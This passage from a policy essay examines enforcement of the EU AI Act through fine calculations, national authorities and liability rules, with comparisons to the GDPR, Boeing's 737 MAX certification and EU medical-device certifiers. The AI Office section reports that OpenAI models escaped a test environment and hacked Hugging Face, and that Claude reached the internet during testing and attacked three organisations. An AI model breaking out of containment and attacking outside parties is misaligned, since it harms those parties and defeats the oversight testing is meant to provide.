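The 2026 amendment extended the lower ceiling on fines to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150m or a balance sheet of up to €129m.

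A €15m fine makes the €2m precaution in the invented example worthwhile for a firm only if the chance of being fined is at least 13%. That assumes the authority imposes the maximum, although it has to consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and whether the company cooperated. If the usual fine is €5m, the chance has to be at least 40%. For the firm with €10bn turnover, the maximum fine is large enough to justify the precaution even if the chance is below 1%.

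A small mid-cap with €150m turnover faces a fine of at most €4.5m, so the €2m precaution is worth its cost only if the probability of a fine is at least 44%. Below about €67m turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is less than €2m, so the firm saves money by skipping the precaution even if it is certain to be fined. The firm with €10m turnover would pay at most €0.3m, less than a sixth of what it saved.

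A precaution that costs a fifth of annual turnover is an extreme case. The Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the requirements and verifying compliance would together cost no more than about €14,500 for an average system. A 5% chance of a €0.3m fine amounts to an expected loss of €15,000, which is slightly more. The lower ceiling may therefore be adequate for missing paperwork, but it is too low for faults that are expensive to fix, such as training data from the wrong industry.

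The lower ceiling is reasonable because a €15m fine would bankrupt a firm with €10m turnover. But the harm depends on how many people the software ranks, and a company with 40 employees can sell to enough hospitals that its software ranks a million applicants.

### Whether withdrawal can make up the difference

Losing sales could hurt a small firm far more than the fine. Suppose the firm with €10m turnover earns €4m a year from its hiring tool. If the authority catches it and only orders a correction, the firm pays the €2m it should have spent earlier on the precaution, plus at most €0.3m. Waiting is then cheaper unless the chance of being caught is at least 87%.

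If the tool is also off the market for six months, the firm loses another €2m and the chance needed to deter it falls to 47%. If the authority's order ends a business worth €10m, and the firm never makes the correction, the chance needed falls to 19%. Withdrawal can therefore deter a small firm, but mainly when it lasts a long time or drives customers away permanently.

Authorities will find it hard to make a provider lose sales. A provider that fixes its software within the deadline may lose none, and keeping a repaired product off the market would be hard to defend as proportionate. A sudden recall also hurts the hospitals using the product, which may be halfway through recruiting. Bad publicity might reduce sales more, if hospitals stop buying from a company after an authority finds that its tool discriminates.

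### Which national authorities exist

Each member state had to designate a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves certifiers, by 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law, nine states had designated both as of 17 June 2026, another 12 had appointed one or had announced plans or proposed legislation, and six had done none of these. The Commission's list of contact points covered eight of the 27 states in March 2026, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026).

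The gaps already affect duties in force. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine. That month, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, found that Denmark had still not designated its supervisor, so Danes had no national body to complain to.

The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, and treats the member states as having met their duty to notify these authorities. The difference probably comes from how authorities are defined, since the AI Act leaves many products to bodies that already inspect things like toys and lifts. Having so many authorities may even make matters worse if each needs its own AI specialist. The Commission's 2021 estimate of at most 675 supervisory staff would provide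 about one person for every three authorities.

The Commission can take a state to court for failing to designate an authority, but a court case doesn't produce inspectors who can test a hiring tool. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that effective enforcement will depend on states giving their authorities adequate resources. A panel of 60 independent experts can advise the authorities. One clear benefit of the postponement is that it gives most of the national inspectors until December 2027 to prepare for high-risk systems.

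### The AI Office and its first cases

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks or take a model off the market, and impose fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

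The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office already had a serious case to ask about, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

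The Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October. In November, it asked how many there had been, which ones affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Both companies replied each time. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people interviewed by Bloomberg who said that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not found either company in breach or fined either of them, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

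It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. In 黃's account, Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argued that the Act plainly doesn't apply to testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that it does apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, and that Hugging Face has European customers.

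Scannell's reading fits the text better for a model that is not yet on sale. But the exclusion covers only what happens before a model goes on the market, so it may not apply to tests of a model already on sale. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship.

The case also started with a disclosure by the company. According to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still have reported the attack, but nobody outside OpenAI would be likely to report a dangerous test result that harmed no one.

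The staff is small for this job. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported a new team of 38 a few days later. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit in September. These figures may include some of the same people.

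The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". These discussions are a reasonable way to learn about a technology that developers understand better than officials do, and they can get a problem fixed faster than a lawsuit, but they don't show whether the developers' answers are true. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power for itself.

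### Who can claim damages

A fine does not compensate the nurse who lost a job. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people like her sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has since accused the Commission of neglecting AI liability, and Uuk reports that other members want to add liability rules to the AI Act itself.

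The revised Product Liability Directive has become law and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, but the victim still has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Suppose a diagnostic app misses the signs of a stroke and a patient is left paralysed. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury,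 is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

These rules allow the AI Act's paperwork to be used in lawsuits as well. A court may see a test log that no official ever requested, and once the Act's safety requirements apply, a breach of them could help a victim win. Self-assessment depends on companies having to pay for the harm they cause, and these rules make that more likely. They may also tempt companies to write less candid files.

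The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination or purely financial loss is not grounds for a claim on its own, so the nurse can't use the directive against the maker of the hiring tool.

She can sue the hospital under discrimination law. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the hospital has to prove that there was none. But getting those facts is difficult. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant who seemed qualified had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to say anything could count against the employer.

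Unless national law removes it, manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This could matter a great deal for new AI systems. But manufacturers can remain liable for defects caused by their own later updates or by their failure to supply a necessary safety update. The directive doesn't require them to carry insurance, so a small company may still be unable to pay damages.

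### What happened with data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has relied on a similar model since May 2018. Companies must comply and be able to show that they do. They assess their own riskiest uses of personal data and usually need no outside approval for them. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR sets no lower ceiling for small firms.

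European authorities had imposed about €7.1bn of these fines by January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper. More than half of that came from Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. The largest fine was €1.2bn, which the Irish authority imposed on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Irish authority had opened its investigation in 2020 and had not proposed a fine. It imposed one because authorities in other countries objected and the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, overruled the Irish position.

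The delays varied just as widely. On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints that Google, Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to consent to the use of their data. France fined Google €50m less than eight months later. Ireland took more than four and a half years to fine Meta €390m over Facebook and Instagram. The French authority had an easier task because it could decide the Google case alone, while the Meta cases had to go through the GDPR's cross-border procedure, in which one country leads and the others can object.

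Fines are also rare. Using official figures for 2018 to 2023, noyb calculated that only about 1.3% of cases ended in a fine. This percentage doesn't measure a lawbreaking company's chance of being caught, since many complaints are unfounded and many breaches never lead to a case. Still, it suggests that a high maximum fine is a poor guide to what a company should expect to pay.

The AI Act avoids one of these problems. A national authority can act against a hiring tool on sale in its own country without waiting for the country where the provider is based, and the AI Office handles general-purpose models centrally. But Marcelin notes that researchers worry enforcement could be uneven because most of the Act still depends on national authorities. The GDPR's authorities also had the advantage of having already supervised companies under a 1995 data protection law.

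## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification by the manufacturer's own staff

Aircraft manufacturers in the United States also do much of their own checking, but under closer supervision than the AI Act requires for hiring software. Before an airline can fly a new model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer's employees can do much of the work for both certificates on the FAA's behalf.

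The FAA created the current programme, Organization Designation Authorization, in 2005. Under it, the FAA authorises a unit of the manufacturer's own employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet the rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years because its own staff is limited and manufacturers' engineers know their products best. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep the new and safety-critical ones. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

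Unlike the company with the hiring tool, Boeing could not deliver a 737 MAX until the FAA had certified the design. Boeing's representatives also had a duty to act for the FAA, which could keep any decision for itself or take back one it had delegated.

Using those powers requires staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office supervising it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new to the job. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

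### How MCAS changed after its safety analysis

The MAX updated a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of the previous version and sat in a different position, which tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions. Boeing wrote software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

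In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that at least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the test. It found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, which no rule required them to do.

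Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1m per plane if the FAA made existing 737 pilots train for the MAX in a simulator. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing between $200m and nearly $400m. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the representatives agreed to the plan.

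At first MCAS was meant to work only in tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser further. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. According to Courthouse News, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes but its certification engineers did not.

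Boeing never updated its safety analysis for the new version. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing thought high speed was the critical case, and assumed that several false activations were no worse than one because the pilots would correct the plane's trim after each. It had classed a false activation as "hazardous", so it had to show that the odds of one were no worse than one in 10 million. Its calculation included a one-in-1,000 chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly, so the system itself could fail one time in 10,000 and still meet the target. The reviewers said this was not the industry's standard approach.

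The FAA initially kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated those too. The reviewers believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The plane crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such a failure. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

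### Insiders who saw the problem

Boeing's internal assessors were competent enough to question the safety of MCAS. In 2015 one of them asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, one of them raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Colleagues discounted these concerns, and the FAA never heard of them.

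In a Boeing survey that November, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Under Boeing's procedures, representatives were also supposed to try to settle problems inside the unit before involving the FAA's experts.

The expertise that justifies delegation didn't always reach Boeing's decision-makers either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond.

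Government officials can be too lenient as well. The committee found that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the Boeing 787's lightning protection. Returning certification work to the FAA would not have been enough if its managers deferred to the company.

Republicans and Democrats in Congress drew different conclusions from the same events. The Republican leaders Sam Graves and Garret Graves said in a statement published by AJOT (*Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*) that the FAA had followed its process and that some of the underlying assumptions needed to be re-evaluated. The Democrats thought that two crashes of a compliant plane showed that the process itself was fundamentally flawed.

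*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, supported part of each view. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in an old model. Any system that treats compliance as proof of safety has the same problem, whoever does the checking.

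### The penalties

In December 2015, before the MAX entered service, Boeing settled 13 FAA investigations into matters such as faulty parts and late reporting. It paid a $12m penalty and could owe another $24m if it failed to improve. It also had to ensure that the two most senior people in its certification unit would not advocate for the company. Boeing redesigned MCAS about three months later. The House committee called the penalties insignificant compared with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80bn over roughly the period of the violations.

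After the crashes the penalties were much larger. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions, including payments of just over $2.5bn:

| Part of the 2021 settlement | Amount |
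|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6m |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77bn |
| Fund for the families of those killed | $500m |

The fine was less than a tenth of the total. It equaled the amount prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, so on its own it would deter only a company that was sure of being caught. In its accounts, Boeing had already set aside the money for the airlines. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

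On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX flying out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without refitting its four bolts, and that no record of the removal existed. It blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and faulted the FAA for weak surveillance of known problems with Boeing's records.

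In May 2024 the Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, partly over how the government would choose an independent monitor.

In 2025 the department gave up on a guilty plea and agreed not to prosecute. Boeing promised about $1.1bn, made up of another $243.6m fine, $444.5m for the families and $455m for its own compliance, safety and quality programmes. It would hire a compliance consultant but have no independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He wrote that he did not think the agreement served the public interest, but that he had no authority to refuse.

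### Whether the penalties changed Boeing

There are signs they did not change enough. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1m for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to sign off a MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The 2016 survey had recorded the same pressure, and the alleged violations came about three years after a $2.5bn settlement.

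Boeing might have behaved worse without the penalties, and one company's history isn't enough to tell. The missing bolts were also a different failure from the one it had paid for, since the 2021 case was about deceiving a regulator and the panel came off because of poor work and record-keeping in a factory. The effect of the fines is also hard to separate from that of the crashes' other costs. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18bn, about 75 times the later criminal fine.

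That sum suggests Boeing had enough to lose. A better explanation for the failures is that the people making each decision didn't expect a crash. Teal did not know how MCAS could fail, and a worker who leaves out a bolt is unlikely to be thinking about a future fine. Larger penalties would do little to reduce such risks unless they also pushed managers to look harder for them.

### Reform, and the return of delegated powers

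Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve each member of a manufacturer's unit and restricts delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and their supervisors may not interfere with the work unit members do for the FAA.

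More supervision takes time. The FAA certified the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, only in August 2026, and Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) reports that the new law significantly prolonged the process. The largest, the MAX 10, followed in October (Holloway, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*, 2026). Boeing also had to redesign an engine anti-icing system that could overheat, which caused part of the delay.

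The FAA also took back some of the delegated work when it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA and Boeing began taking weekly turns at these final checks in September 2025. They reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 planes. The agency said its inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

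Having company staff and officials check planes in alternate weeks is a sensible way to test an internal assessor, because it shows whether the staff pass planes that an official would have stopped. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, which covered only the final check on finished planes. It doesn't show how they would judge a new design like MCAS, when an honest answer could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

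### The case for delegation

Delegation has a long record in its favour. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers did most of their own certification work. The Senate Commerce Committee cites an FAA figure that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved. It recommended more experienced FAA engineers and freer contact between them and Boeing's representatives.

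However, the record reflects the whole aviation system, including pilot training, maintenance and the lessons of earlier crashes, so it cannot show how much delegation contributed. Without delegation, the FAA would have had to recruit many of the engineers in Boeing's unit of 1,500 or certify far fewer planes. The inspector general still found the agency short of engineering resources in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

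### What carries over to AI

Like Boeing, an AI developer knows its product far better than the regulator does, and its internal assessors work for managers who have a launch date. When Boeing redesigned MCAS, which it had already assessed, it decided that the change needed no new safety analysis. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool makes the same kind of decision when it updates the tool. It may do so several times a year, whereas the MAX took almost five years from application to certificate.

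The FAA's engineers could also judge a design against decades of detailed standards, though even those had fallen behind complex automation. AI lacks this advantage because most of the AI Act's standards are still unfinished.

Plane crashes are also impossible to overlook, and flight recorders and independent investigators help to explain them. Investigators connected two crashes on different continents to the same software within months. When a hiring tool ranks older nurses too low, the harm is easy to miss, and no accident board has a duty to find out why they didn't get the job.

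## European medical devices: private certifiers and their shortage

Before a heart valve or an insulin pump goes on sale in Europe, an outside certifier called a notified body has to check it. Unlike Boeing's representatives, notified bodies don't work for the manufacturer, but the manufacturer chooses and pays them. The AI Act requires the same type of certifier for some biometric systems. After one notified body missed a fraud that affected hundreds of thousands of women, the European Union set much stricter standards for them, and then found it had too few to do the work.

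### How a manufacturer gets its certificate

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 sorts devices by risk, from class I (a wheelchair, for example) to class III (a heart valve). Makers of most class I devices assess their own devices, and all other makers need a certificate from a certifier called a notified body. A manufacturer can approach any notified body in the EU designated for its type of device, compare quotations and sign a contract. It may not apply to two at once for the same assessment, which stops it from choosing the more favorable of two opinions, but it can still choose the notified body it expects to be most lenient.

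The certifier visits the factory to assess the quality management system, including how the company controls its suppliers and handles complaints. It also examines the technical documentation, which covers the design, risk analysis, test results and clinical evidence. It reads this file for every type of class III implant, but only for a sample of lower-risk devices. After issuing a certificate, it must return at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

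A national authority decides which companies may act as certifiers and monitors them afterwards. Experts from the Commission and other member states join the initial assessment, because some countries used to be much less strict than others. Officials therefore mostly inspect the certifiers, and may never see a particular device unless it starts to fail.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France and 47,000 in Britain. French surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and in March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory, discovered the fraud and stopped sales. A British expert group later concluded that PIP implants were about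 twice as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic in the long term.

PIP had a valid certificate throughout. It had hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company, to audit its quality system (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff used the advance notice to hide the evidence. A court convicted him of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

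By then PIP was insolvent, and so judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, and victims turned to the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that business records, surprise audits or product tests could have exposed PIP, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Checking the records would probably have been cheapest, since invoices show how much approved gel a company buys.

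According to CMS's summary, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that the law then in force put certifiers under no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. They had to investigate further only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. This gave certifiers an incentive to check less, because they would then be less likely to find such evidence.

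The court also held that certifiers exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*). Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after the discovery, the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The same factory audits therefore led to no liability for the certifier in Germany but exposed it to thousands of claims in France.

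### Why the certifier missed it

The audit's scope explains most of the failure, and the notice PIP received before each visit explains the rest. TÜV Rheinland checked whether PIP had a proper system for making implants and whether the design on paper was safe. A company can pass both checks while putting something else in the product. A thorough auditor with the same scope and the same ten years might well have missed the fraud too.

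Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep a client, and the company has always said that PIP deceived it. But Europe had about 80 device certifiers at the time, and one that insisted on surprise visits when the law didn't require them risked losing customers to the others. Some competed on leniency more openly. In 2012, reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant with a dangerous design and found a Slovak certifier ready to approve it.

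Most bad products, unlike PIP's, don't involve deliberate fraud. An honest manufacturer's poor test is easier to catch because a competent reader can find the weakness in the file. The gaps in the hiring tool's test log are this kind of weakness.

Enforcement after sale caught PIP only after implants had ruptured for years and alert surgeons had noticed, and it left most victims with no one solvent to sue. A single unannounced visit to compare PIP's gel purchases with the number of implants might have caught the company a decade earlier.

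### Stricter certifiers, and fewer of them

The EU began tightening control in 2013 by sending joint teams to assess certifiers and telling certifiers to make surprise visits. Many left the business or lost part of their designation, and by 2017 fewer than 60 remained. The 2017 regulation then made them all reapply under tougher rules on staff qualifications, independence and clinical expertise. It also barred lead auditors from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 certifiers had qualified.

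These 20 had to re-examine devices the old certifiers had already approved, as well as new ones. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission paid for, has surveyed all the certifiers several times a year to track the result.

| | Certifiers | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
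| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

(One of the 53 certifiers handles only laboratory tests, which have their own regulation.)

The gap of almost 15,000 between applications and certificates in February 2026 is only a rough measure of how many applications were still waiting. The application total includes those that the certifier refused or the manufacturer withdrew, and one application can lead to several certificates. The total also includes 9,724 applications to change an existing certificate, and many of the certificates are reissues. Excluding both still leaves a large gap, with about 23,000 applications and about 9,700 first-time certificates.

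Half of the certifiers that had issued certificates for both a quality system and a product typically took 13 to 18 months to do so after signing the contract, and another two-fifths took longer. Applicants usually waited less than two months for a contract, but for 1,325 applications the wait was more than six months.

Certifiers seem to be responsible for only part of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of the 2025 figures, reports that the file spent 58% of the time with the manufacturer and 42% with the certifier. On a 15-month assessment, that is about nine months and six months. Only 14 of the 52 certifiers said in 2026 that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Few applicants seem to have been turned away for lack of capacity. Certifiers gave insufficient resources as the reason for 30 refusals, compared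 with 156 for devices outside their designation. So part of what manufacturers describe as a shortage of certifiers is the difficulty of meeting a higher standard. But a busy certifier can make applicants wait without refusing anyone, and the refusal figures would not include those delays.

A newly designated certifier also adds little capacity at first. In February 2026, 13 of the 52 certifiers had not yet issued a certificate covering both a quality system and a product.

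The backlog may have started to shrink. In the year to February 2026, certifiers issued about 5,800 certificates while the number of applications rose by about 4,400, although some certifiers changed how they count applications. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* suggests that output is no longer growing. Members of Team-NB, the certifiers' association, had issued 11,292 certificates by the end of 2024 and 16,453 a year later, a rise of 45% after a doubling the year before. The growth rate fell mostly because the starting total was larger. Members issued about 5,600 certificates in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025.

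### The deadline that moved

The regulation originally let manufacturers sell devices under their old certificates until May 2024 at the latest. By October 2022, certifiers had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, while about 23,000 old certificates were still valid. The European Commission feared shortages of devices, and in 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply by May 2024 and sign a contract with a certifier by that September.

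The EU seems to have had little choice but to postpone the deadline. In February 2024, three months before the old deadline, certifiers had issued fewer than 7,000 certificates. Even if each had replaced an old one, about 16,000 old certificates would have expired, and hospitals would have lost products they used every day.

But the extension also delayed the reform's benefits. A device that a certifier approved in 2017, under the rules that had let PIP through, may still be on sale in 2028. Because the EU raised the standard for every certifier and every device at once, it applied the new standard to new devices straight away but to many existing ones only about a decade after passing the law. A slower plan that began with implants might have brought the most dangerous products under the new rules sooner.

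A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between certifiers' quality and their capacity. Suppose 100 new devices are waiting for certificates. Ninety-nine would each spare two patients a year from serious harm, but one has a hidden fault and would seriously injure 500 people. A good certifier has an 80% chance of finding the fault, so its check spares 400 people on average. If the check delays all the devices by 15 months, about 250 patients suffer harm that the devices would have prevented, so the check is still worthwhile. With a two-year delay, that harm reaches about 400 patients and cancels the gain. A poor certifier with a 20% chance of finding the fault spares only 100 people on average, so even a six-month delay would cancel the benefit of its check.

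In the example, a good certifier is better than a quick one unless it takes too long, and the time limit depends on how many devices are dangerous. If one device in 1,000 were dangerous, the good certifier would have to finish in about ten weeks to be the better choice.

### What happened to products and patients

A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited by RAPS, found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules. We can't tell from the study how many patients went without, because a company may have dropped an outdated catheter that three competitors also sell, or the only one that fits a newborn. Small markets are the bigger worry, because a certificate costs much the same whether the company sells 200 devices a year or 200,000. BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents European medical societies, complained that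 the EU has no certification route adapted to devices for children or for rare diseases, and that manufacturers cannot look up which certifiers know about a rare type of device.

The Commission evaluated the regulations in 2025 and concluded that they had strengthened safety and transparency, but at a high and often disproportionate cost, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices among the problems.

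There is less evidence that the reform improved safety than that it caused delays. Rules that demand clinical data and surprise visits should make devices safer, and the certifiers' refusals and long exchanges with manufacturers suggest that they now read the files closely. Researchers would need to compare injuries before and after the reform to know whether fewer patients suffer harm. That comparison is difficult because the EU's new device database was years late, and using its first parts became compulsory only in May 2026. Many devices also still have their old certificates, so the old and new systems overlap. The evidence is also likely to be biased towards delays, because manufacturers notice when a product is 18 months late, while nobody can identify the patients who would have received a bad implant.

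### The Commission's second reform

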